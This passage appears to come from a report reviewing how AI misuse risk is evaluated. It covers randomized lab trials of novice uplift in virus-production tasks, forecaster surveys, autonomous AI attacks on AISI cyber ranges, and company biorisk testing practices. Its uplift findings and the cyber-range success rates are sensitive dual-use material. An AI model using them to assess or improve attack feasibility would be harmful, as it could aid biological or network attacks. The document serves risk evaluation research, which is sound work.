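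Early studies of planning found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, attack plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than plans written without it. OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

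Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer result. In a trial with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.7. But the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. If an actor needs a fully viable plan to get past the planning link, nobody in either group got past it, and the higher scores show only that the AI group came closer.

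### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of an execution link in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and low-risk materials, but no protocols or human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

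The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports the success rates for each task.

| Core task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
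| All three | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came close, and was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner.

Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks would again mislead an evaluator. The products are 2.0% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, but several times as many people completed all three tasks as these figures predict. As with the skilled and unskilled attackers earlier, the same capable people probably kept succeeding. Participants also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The products also get the direction of the difference wrong. The AI group's product is 1.7 times the internet group's, but slightly fewer people in the AI group completed all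 three tasks. An evaluator who had tested each task on a separate group of people would have had only these products to estimate how many people could complete all three.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main measure. The AI group did make more progress within tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

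The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an article for the research organisation METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. He puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial isn't always more expensive to create than an information test. The question sets are far easier to reuse, because evaluators can run them on every new model, whereas four new frontier models came out while the trial was in progress. But Righetti points out that models now tend to beat most such question sets within months, which shortens their useful life.

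The other public laboratory trial with AI and a control group is much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone. The paper is also inconsistent about the control group, reporting three successes after two attempts but describing only two successes.

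The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments, each of which participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. They also want procedures that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, which leaves room for AI to make a difference. The larger trial met that condition, but its procedure was so hard that hardly anyone completed it with AI either.

### What the larger trial could detect

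Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With success rates near 5%, a trial of the same size provides much less information.

Suppose AI raised the success rate from 5% to 15%. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting that rise, using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, would need about 140 people per group. The formula is

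n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85))² / 0.1²

where 0.1 is both the average of the two rates and the difference between them. The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and would need about 110 people per group. With about 76, its chance of detecting the rise was roughly two thirds. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or 17%, to show a significant advantage.

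The trial was too small to reliably detect a ten-point rise in the success rate, but its results are still hard to reconcile with one. Four successes in 77 and five in 76 give a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7, which excludes a rise of ten points.

The interval for the ratio of the two success rates is less reassuring, at 0.24 to 2.62. An evaluator needs a ratio to apply an uplift in the product formula, and the main result is consistent with AI more than doubling R at this link. The two intervals are compatible because the success rate without AI is uncertain. If it is 4%, multiplying it by 2.62 adds only 6.5 points.

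For some decisions, the success rate with AI matters more than the uplift. In the biological example, the company would add safeguards if laboratory work succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Four successes in 77 give an upper limit of about 13% on the success rate, so the company could have left the safeguards out if the participants and tasks resembled the real actors and work. But 13% is far above the 2.5% that would rule out the harm regardless of the other links.

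The trial resembles a real attempt only in part. The participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. Participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. These choices could make the success rates higher than in a real attempt. But a real actor might have more than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but uploading more images or using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

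### How the trial changed people's estimates

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues measured how much a result changed informed people's beliefs, which is rarely done for AI evaluations. Before the results were known, they asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

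The median virologist was furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, at 8% and 16%. The differences between groups could be due to chance, but they are a reason for caution when asking specialists how likely a link is to hold. If the company in the biological example had relied on the virologists, it would have put the laboratory link above its 25% threshold even without AI.

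Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A repeat could therefore be useful to a decision-maker who shared these beliefs and would act at a risk of 0.5%, but not to one who would act only at 2%.

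The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But they had overestimated AI's effect in the first trial and may have overcorrected.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

How long the 2025 result stays relevant depends on why so few people finished. If the others lacked hands-on skill, a model with better biological knowledge might not help much, but a newer model could make a large difference if the problem was bad advice from the models.

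In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of past weapons programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best-known case for the importance of skill. She argues that money, materials and documents were not enough for these programmes, because laboratory skill passes slowly between people and depends on a well-run organisation. The Los Alamos researchers also consider skill, rather than knowledge, the main barrier for many untrained people.

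Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that people overstate this barrier. They report that AI models can accurately guide a user through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and Chan and colleagues contrast this finding with the disappointing trial results. But accurate guidance is evidence about an information-access link, and doesn't show how often a novice who received the guidance would succeed.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. This affects which route belongs in the chain, because even if a difficult procedure stops most novices, they could still complete the laboratory link by an easier route.

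The trial offers some support to both sides. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests people can learn some practical skills by watching others. Still, more than 90% of participants failed to complete the three core tasks in the time available.

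Many of the failures occurred during DNA assembly, partly because participants lacked information. They had to choose the right materials from a long list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but its requests were no more likely to be correct.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This weakens the case for relying on the 2025 result, but it doesn't show how many more people would have finished with better advice.

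The UK government made a stronger claim in December 2025. DSIT's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. This is consistent with the trial if it refers to individual tasks, but not if it means that AI had greatly increased the number of novices who could complete a long series of tasks.

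No published trial appears to have tested people using 2026 models in a laboratory. The most direct evidence on novices at this link comes from models more than a year old, while the best evidence on newer models is about the quality of their advice.

### When a machine does the handling

How much hands-on skill matters also depends on whether the actor has to do the work by hand. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that correspond to steps in obtaining dangerous DNA. One was to write code that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. This task lies between information access and execution, because the model's output directly controls a physical process.

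Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent a total of 175 hours on the three tasks. Every model tested outscored the median biologist on all three. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two models from 2026 scored perfectly in all ten runs. Many of the biologists' mistakes were in programming, so their low scores don't mean they would have done badly at the bench.

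The researchers then checked whether the code worked in a real laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, and an assistant who gave it instructions, photographs and error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. With only three experiments, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 37%, but the results show that a model can get past this step with a robot and some help.

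In this case, the laboratory results were better than the simulation results, probably because the assistant kept sending errors back until the code ran. A simulation can therefore understate what an AI system would achieve with a persistent user.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a more recent system, AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner notes that such automation can reduce the practical skill users need. But people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and the study didn't measure what novices could do with it. An evaluator who expects actors to have such a laboratory should probably draw a separate route for them, with access to the equipment as one of its links.

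### Attacks on computer networks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial with human participants, run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three chains of attack from beginning to end, and half of them had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

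AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. It helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Similarly, in the biology trial, the AI group got further through the tasks but was no more likely to finish the core sequence. Safeguards may have reduced the effect, since half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer.

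AISI also tests models working alone on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one range, the model starts inside a company's network and attempts a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full control, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

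More successes soon followed. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as for a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results AISI announced in December for Zero Energy, a much better protected range.

| Announced in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
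|---|---|---|---|
| April | 32-step range | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | 32-step range | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | 32-step range | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

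The rise from three to six successes on the 32-step range is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The December result is much clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed an attack on Zero Energy, while its two successors always did, even though Sol had been the best model on the 32-step range in the summer, according to The Decoder.

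End-to-end tests are especially informative for a chain this long. A model that passed each of 32 steps independently 96.3% of the time would complete the whole attack 30% of the time. Raising its success rate at each step to 98.4% would double that to 60%. An evaluator would need about 900 attempts with each model to detect this difference on a single step, but far fewer to detect it across the whole chain.

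Running such a test is also cheap. The median run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The biology trial cost about $12,400 per participant, enough for about 74 runs with the cheaper model. The run costs exclude building the range, which took five months. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), models solved the range the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, while The Jakarta Post reports just over five.

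These tests cover only part of a threat chain. The 32-step range starts after the attacker has entered the network, and it has no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It is also smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards.

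A company could use the December result to show that the links inside a similar network can hold, but not that the whole chain holds against a defended company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. For a company with such a team, evading detection may now be the most useful link to test.

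### Has success with information predicted success in execution?

The two largest biology studies used many of the same 2025 models. In one, AI multiplied novices' accuracy on computer-based problems by 4.16. In the other, the best estimate of the multiplier for a typical laboratory task was 1.42. The studies had different participants and tasks, and one counted correct answers while the other counted people who succeeded. One pair of studies can't establish how closely the two kinds of success are related. Still, using a result from computer-based problems for a laboratory link would be risky, since putting 4.16 into the product formula instead of 1.42 would make R almost three times as high.

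Results on narrow cyber tasks have been a better guide, though not a perfect one. Each task tests one skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks and was the first model to complete the 32-step range. But The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an openly available model, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow tasks and did worse on the range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who relied on the narrow tasks would have overestimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's ability to carry out a long attack.

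The narrow tasks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. By May, the newer Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 could do the same when there was no limit on how much text it processed. Both models still had room to improve on the 32-step range.

The difference between biology and cyber may be due to who carries out the work. In AISI's tests, the model that finds a weakness also exploits it and gets immediate feedback on whether the attempt worked. A novice in a laboratory has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. The robot experiments fit this explanation because the model wrote the robot's instructions and received its error messages. But there were only three of these experiments, so the explanation remains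 tentative.

Information tests used to be more useful for ruling out harm. As METR explains, companies could treat a model's failure to match experts on biology questions as evidence that it posed little risk. Leading models now beat experts on most of those questions, so their scores no longer provide that evidence. The biology trial shows that a high score doesn't establish success in the laboratory either.

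A better information test would use the problems that stopped people in the laboratory. An evaluator could ask a new model questions that the models in the 2025 trial answered wrongly. If the new model still gave bad advice, another $1.9 million trial would be unlikely to find much uplift. If it answered nearly all of them correctly, the 2025 result would be a poor guide to the laboratory link, and a new trial would be more likely to change the company's decision.

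## Why evaluators have mostly measured access to information

Laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' are rare. By mid-2026, researchers had published about eleven trials that compared people with and without AI on biological tasks, or nine if a trial with two kinds of participant is counted once. Only Hong's trial and the Los Alamos pilot took place in a laboratory. In the others, participants answered questions, made predictions or wrote plans. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, so there seems to be no public measurement of how AI affects experienced biologists' laboratory work. These counts come from a broad but unsystematic search, which may have missed some trials.

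### What companies test

AI companies' own reports show a similar imbalance. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight companies' biological tests. Benchmarks, which they define as closed questions that a computer marks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of the companies' other tests were laboratory trials. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently released nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

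A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial among seven developers. That trial, run by Anthropic, tested only planning. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had just the internet, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards.

More recent reports don't show a shift toward laboratory tests. The contents page of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten biological tests, including an uplift trial and two rounds of expert probing, and none of the titles mentions laboratory work. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran five biological tests, all automated. It left out expert probing, uplift trials and anything else that needed human participants because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had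 already assessed. Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence of a trend, but it shows which tests a company keeps when it wants to save effort.

The public record may exaggerate the imbalance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers, their technical bottlenecks and AI safety assessments is kept confidential to prevent misuse. A government could therefore have run laboratory trials without publishing the results.

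### Cost, law and company policy

Ho and Berg consider cost a likely reason for the lack of laboratory trials. A question set isn't always cheaper to create than a laboratory trial, so the saving comes mainly from reusing the question set.

Anthropic ran its automated tests on several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. To do the same in a laboratory, it would need new participants for every version, because people who have already done the tasks are no longer novices. Evaluators can also reuse the human results from a question set. For one of the Opus 5 tests, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had collected 57 human scores since 2018, and Anthropic can compare any new model's score with them.

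Time constrains evaluators as much as money does. Participants in Hong's trial had eight weeks for the laboratory tasks alone. Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, ready by September 2026, within about two months of Opus 5. Hong's trial also involved much more work than Anthropic's planning trial, which took at most 40 person-days if both groups had ten members who used both days. Hong's 153 participants had 39 laboratory sessions each, or almost 6,000 in total.

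The legal limits on realistic trials also apply to reporting them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, just publishing the results of a study on AI assistance with weapons could accidentally break national security laws or weapons treaties. Publication can also spread harmful information. These limits explain why evaluators don't test the dangerous steps directly, but not why they so seldom test harmless substitutes. Both public laboratory trials tested such substitutes, using low-risk materials.

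Companies' safety policies may also favour tests of information, because they define thresholds by what a model can do. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for new biological or chemical weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Such a team already has the money and the laboratory and lacks only the expert, so comparing the model with experts on computer-based tasks is a reasonable test.

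This explanation works less well for Anthropic's lower threshold, which led it to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That threshold concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. They would have to do the laboratory work, but Anthropic still relied on written tests. A threshold based on what a model can do can also require execution. For example, OpenAI's highest level for cyber risk requires the model to carry out the attack.

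In biology, execution depends on people and equipment that the developer doesn't control. According to Ho and Berg, sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons object that novices lack the physical skills learned through practice, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Companies' tests address the first objection poorly and the second only marginally. An AI company can retrain its model or filter its answers after a bad result, but it can't do much about who has access to a laboratory.

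That is an understandable reason to concentrate on the model, but a poor reason to ignore execution when estimating risk. Expensive safeguards against novices may achieve little if novices nearly always fail at lab work, but could be well worth the money if they often succeed. Ho and Berg also point out that many people already have access to laboratories, so the second objection may be weaker than it seems.

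Finally, evaluators use the tests that exist. Jackson and colleagues criticize researchers for quantifying what they have data for, and that criticism fits biology well. Ho and Berg found that companies most often used three public benchmarks, and only one, the Virology Capabilities Test, focuses on practical knowledge relevant to producing dangerous viruses. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

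FutureHouse, a research organisation, designed LAB-Bench, the second of the three benchmarks, to find out whether AI could be a useful research assistant. In one part, models must find errors that the question-writers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg observe that a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge and was meant to help researchers make models forget such knowledge. Neither benchmark was built to test a link in a threat chain, so companies probably chose them because they were available.

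### How cyber tests compare

If cost is the main reason for the imbalance, we would expect evaluators to test execution more often where it is cheap. They do so in cyber offence, where AISI runs inexpensive tests on its simulated networks. Participants in Jackson's workshop welcomed these networks as a move towards more realistic tests.

Developers test execution too. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 compares the model with earlier ones on tests that include developing exploits for software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level because it believes the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

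Evaluators don't always test the whole chain, even when doing so is inexpensive. Bengio and colleagues report that most cyber evaluations still test isolated skills instead of a full attack. Results on such tests can also be misleading. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but didn't solve a single problem in a professional one.

Cyber also differs from biology in ways other than cost. Cyber tests don't require recruiting participants, and they face fewer legal obstacles because attacking one's own simulated network harms no one. The substitute can also be more realistic, since a practice network can run the same software as a company's network, while a harmless microbe is a different organism from a dangerous one. Comparing the two fields therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to cost.

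Comparisons within each field are more useful. The parts of a cyberattack that involve other people, such as deceiving an employee or avoiding a security team, are expensive to simulate, and the benchmarks and ranges described earlier mostly leave them out. In biology, Liu and colleagues tested a form of execution once a robot could do the handling. In both fields, evaluators have tested execution more where they didn't need to recruit people. The cases are few, but they suggest that much of the imbalance comes from the cost and delay of working with human participants, more than from law or company policy.

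### Ruling a threat out early

When models were weak, evaluators had good reason to start by asking them questions. A company that could show its model lacked essential knowledge had found a broken link in the threat chain and didn't need to run a laboratory trial. This fits the ordering rule, which often puts a cheap test first.

Luca Righetti describes how this worked in a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI models already knew a lot of biology. On a difficult test from the UK's AI Safety Institute, they did as well as PhD students who could spend an hour on each question and look up anything. But when FutureHouse asked models to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, they did much worse than PhD-level researchers. Righetti argues that a company could reasonably have released its model based on that result, since an AI system that can't solve such problems probably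 won't help a terrorist much.

An example with invented numbers shows why failing an easy knowledge test can be so reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice through the whole chain. Such a model would pass the test 99% of the time, and a harmless model would pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 0.4%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 38%, because many harmless models also pass, and the evaluator would then need a harder test.

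A failed test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost never fail it. In the FutureHouse study, the human experts could use tools such as web search and the models couldn't, so the models might have done much better in normal use. In an extreme case from cybersecurity, an early study reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2% on tests involving one common type of software flaw, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% when Google's security researchers gave it better tools. Part of that increase came from the newer model, but a company that relied on the first result could have been badly wrong about what was possible. Attackers will use whatever tools are available, so a failure rules out a threat only if the evaluator gave the model those tools too.

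Companies also could not rely on such failures for long. AISI put the same 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.

### When nearly every model passes

Suppose that in the earlier example, harmless models improve until 98% of them pass the knowledge test. A pass now raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 20.2%. The evaluator would learn something from a failure, but fewer than one model in fifty would fail. The test still costs little, but it is hardly worth running to decide whether a model is safe.

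By June 2025, models had largely saturated two of the three most common biology benchmarks in Ho and Berg's review. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which can still distinguish between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on it in 2026, compared with 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8. But expert virologists score only 0.221, even on questions in their own specialities, so evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out expert-level knowledge in a model, although no model is close to a perfect score.

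A high score doesn't show that the threat is real, either. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model for this kind of work, partly because Opus 5 tended to spend a long time checking its own results unproductively. The tests hadn't measured this difference, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may not capture how people use a model in a real research setting.

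A test that replaces a saturated one may soon become saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a different area, tests of whether models resist malicious instructions. OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them, but Astra already succeeds 99.99% of the time on one of the newer tests it kept.

Companies became more cautious when they could no longer rule out danger early. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra biological safeguards. Anthropic hadn't found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautions with GPT-5. Ho and Berg think Anthropic's decision was largely justified, although they didn't find strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

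A company that already has safeguards gains little from confirming that its model knows a lot of biology, because another high score wouldn't change what it does. A test is worth running if it could show that the present safeguards are unnecessary or that much stronger measures are needed. In biology, showing either would require testing laboratory work.

### Righetti's case for harder tests

Righetti thinks companies were making their tests harder too gradually. If an AI system fails a test, it is probably safe, but if it passes, someone can always object that the real task is harder. For example, a model might answer an expert's questions correctly, but a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. Even if a laboratory study found that AI helped beginners, people could argue that the study made the work too easy. Righetti warned in 2024 that models might match experts on every available test by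 2025 or 2026, leaving decision-makers without evidence strong enough to justify costly action.

His prediction about test scores was largely right for biology. He was less right about inaction, because companies added safeguards without stronger evidence. But filters burden companies far less than the measures that concerned him most, such as pausing development or securing a model so that nobody can steal it. For those measures, he suggests starting with a test that almost everyone would accept and working backwards.

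In his hypothetical trial, people without expertise would have three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI as a mentor and half would have only the internet. Each would receive $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory resembling one in a garage. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and teach themselves the skills. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. A trusted team working with law enforcement could complete any steps too dangerous for participants.

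Hong's trial partly resembled this, but Righetti's version would test more links and the handovers between them. It would also cost much more. With the 140 people per group calculated earlier, paying each participant $50,000 would alone come to $14 million.

Righetti also wants companies to agree beforehand on what result would justify action, and asks whether a success rate of 5% or 50% among participants would be enough. The threshold depends on the decision. In the biological example, two groups make an attempt each year, the effect link holds a quarter of the time, and the company adds safeguards if R is above 0.05. If the trial covered all the earlier links and its participants resembled the attackers, the company should add safeguards once more than 10% succeeded with AI, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 is 0.05. A success rate of 5% would give an R of 0.025, and 50% would give 0.25.

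### Would the results arrive too late?

The usual reply is that such a trial takes so long that its results are out of date when they appear. Bengio and colleagues make this criticism of earlier uplift studies, and it applies to Hong's trial too. A company can't delay every release for a three-month trial. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals instead, perhaps every six months, with quicker tests in between.

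How quickly a trial becomes outdated also depends on its result. A trial that rules a threat in can stay useful for years, because if novices succeed with today's model, a better one is unlikely to make them fail unless its safeguards are stronger. A trial that rules a threat out may last only until the next big improvement, which might let novices succeed. Righetti's proposal is strongest for evidence that question sets can't provide.

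Researchers who want a clean comparison between people with and without AI also have reason to make it soon. Participants in Jackson's workshop expected that as people come to use AI in all their work, it would become harder to measure what they can do without it. Members of a control group recruited in 2030 may have relied on AI throughout their education.

A more serious objection is that even an expensive trial might not settle the argument. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory study could overestimate or underestimate uplift, for reasons like those that limit Hong's trial. Righetti's design reduces this problem by giving participants money and time and letting them organise the work, but it can't remove the problem because nobody knows how a volunteer's motivation compares with a terrorist's.

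*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. Its researchers don't think regulators or designers currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This approach would allow much smaller and cheaper trials. But a company deciding whether to release a model does need a yes-or-no answer, and a few detailed case histories can't show whether 2% or 20% of people would succeed.

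### Stating which link a test stands for

Better reporting could keep readers from inferring too much from an information test, though it wouldn't produce more laboratory trials. Righetti helped write the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which drew on consultations with 23 experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society. It scores a company's report on 28 criteria, with a full point, half a point or nothing for each. Three of the criteria concern the connection between a test and the threat.

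To meet the first, a company must name the capability the test measures and the threat it relates to, including the type of actor and the form of misuse. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and mention any major difference from real-world conditions. In this report's terms, the company must identify the link and justify the proxy task.

The second criterion requires the company to state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability, or that it lacks one. For full credit, the company must also give the score ranges and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. The standard gives the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability. A higher score would be only minor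 evidence that it has this ability, and the company would need to test further.

For the third, the company must give at least one sample question and answer, and it gets full credit if it says how representative they are. It can remove dangerous details. Elsewhere in the standard, a company can withhold sensitive information without losing points if it shows that information to an independent body, and that body confirms this in the report.

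Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 already does some of this. It sorts the tests by threat and gives a score above which Anthropic considers a result notable, such as 0.80 on a set of long virology tasks. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two tasks in that set. But calling a result notable is not the same as concluding that the model has the capability, and a reader would still want to know what Anthropic would conclude from a score of 0.79.

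STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves, and its first version is mainly for benchmarks, with only preliminary advice on uplift studies. A company could therefore get full marks without ever testing execution. The criteria apply to one test at a time, so they also don't require a list of the links the company hasn't tested. An evaluator can easily add one. The list for Opus 5, using the links of the biological example, would look like this.

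| Link | Biological tests of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Information | Virology questions with images, and two tests of designing or predicting biological sequences |
| Planning and acquisition | Long virology tasks, and a test of whether DNA designs would pass suppliers' screening |
| Laboratory work | None |
| Effect | None |

Even at the second link, the tests cover only work on a computer, because the model doesn't have to obtain anything. For each empty row, the company could add the probability it assumes and the source of that number. If it took the laboratory figure from Hong's trial, for example, readers would know that the assumption is based on novices and models from 2025.

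## Ranking the links of a published risk model

To fill the empty rows of such a list, a company needs a probability for each link it hasn't tested. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates one for every stage of an attack with an engineered virus. These estimates test the simple rules better than the invented numbers in the four-link example, because Righetti gives a range for each and other people have reviewed them.

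He considers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, make a known virus and release it to cause an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Since he leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, he regards his estimates as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

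### The six parameters

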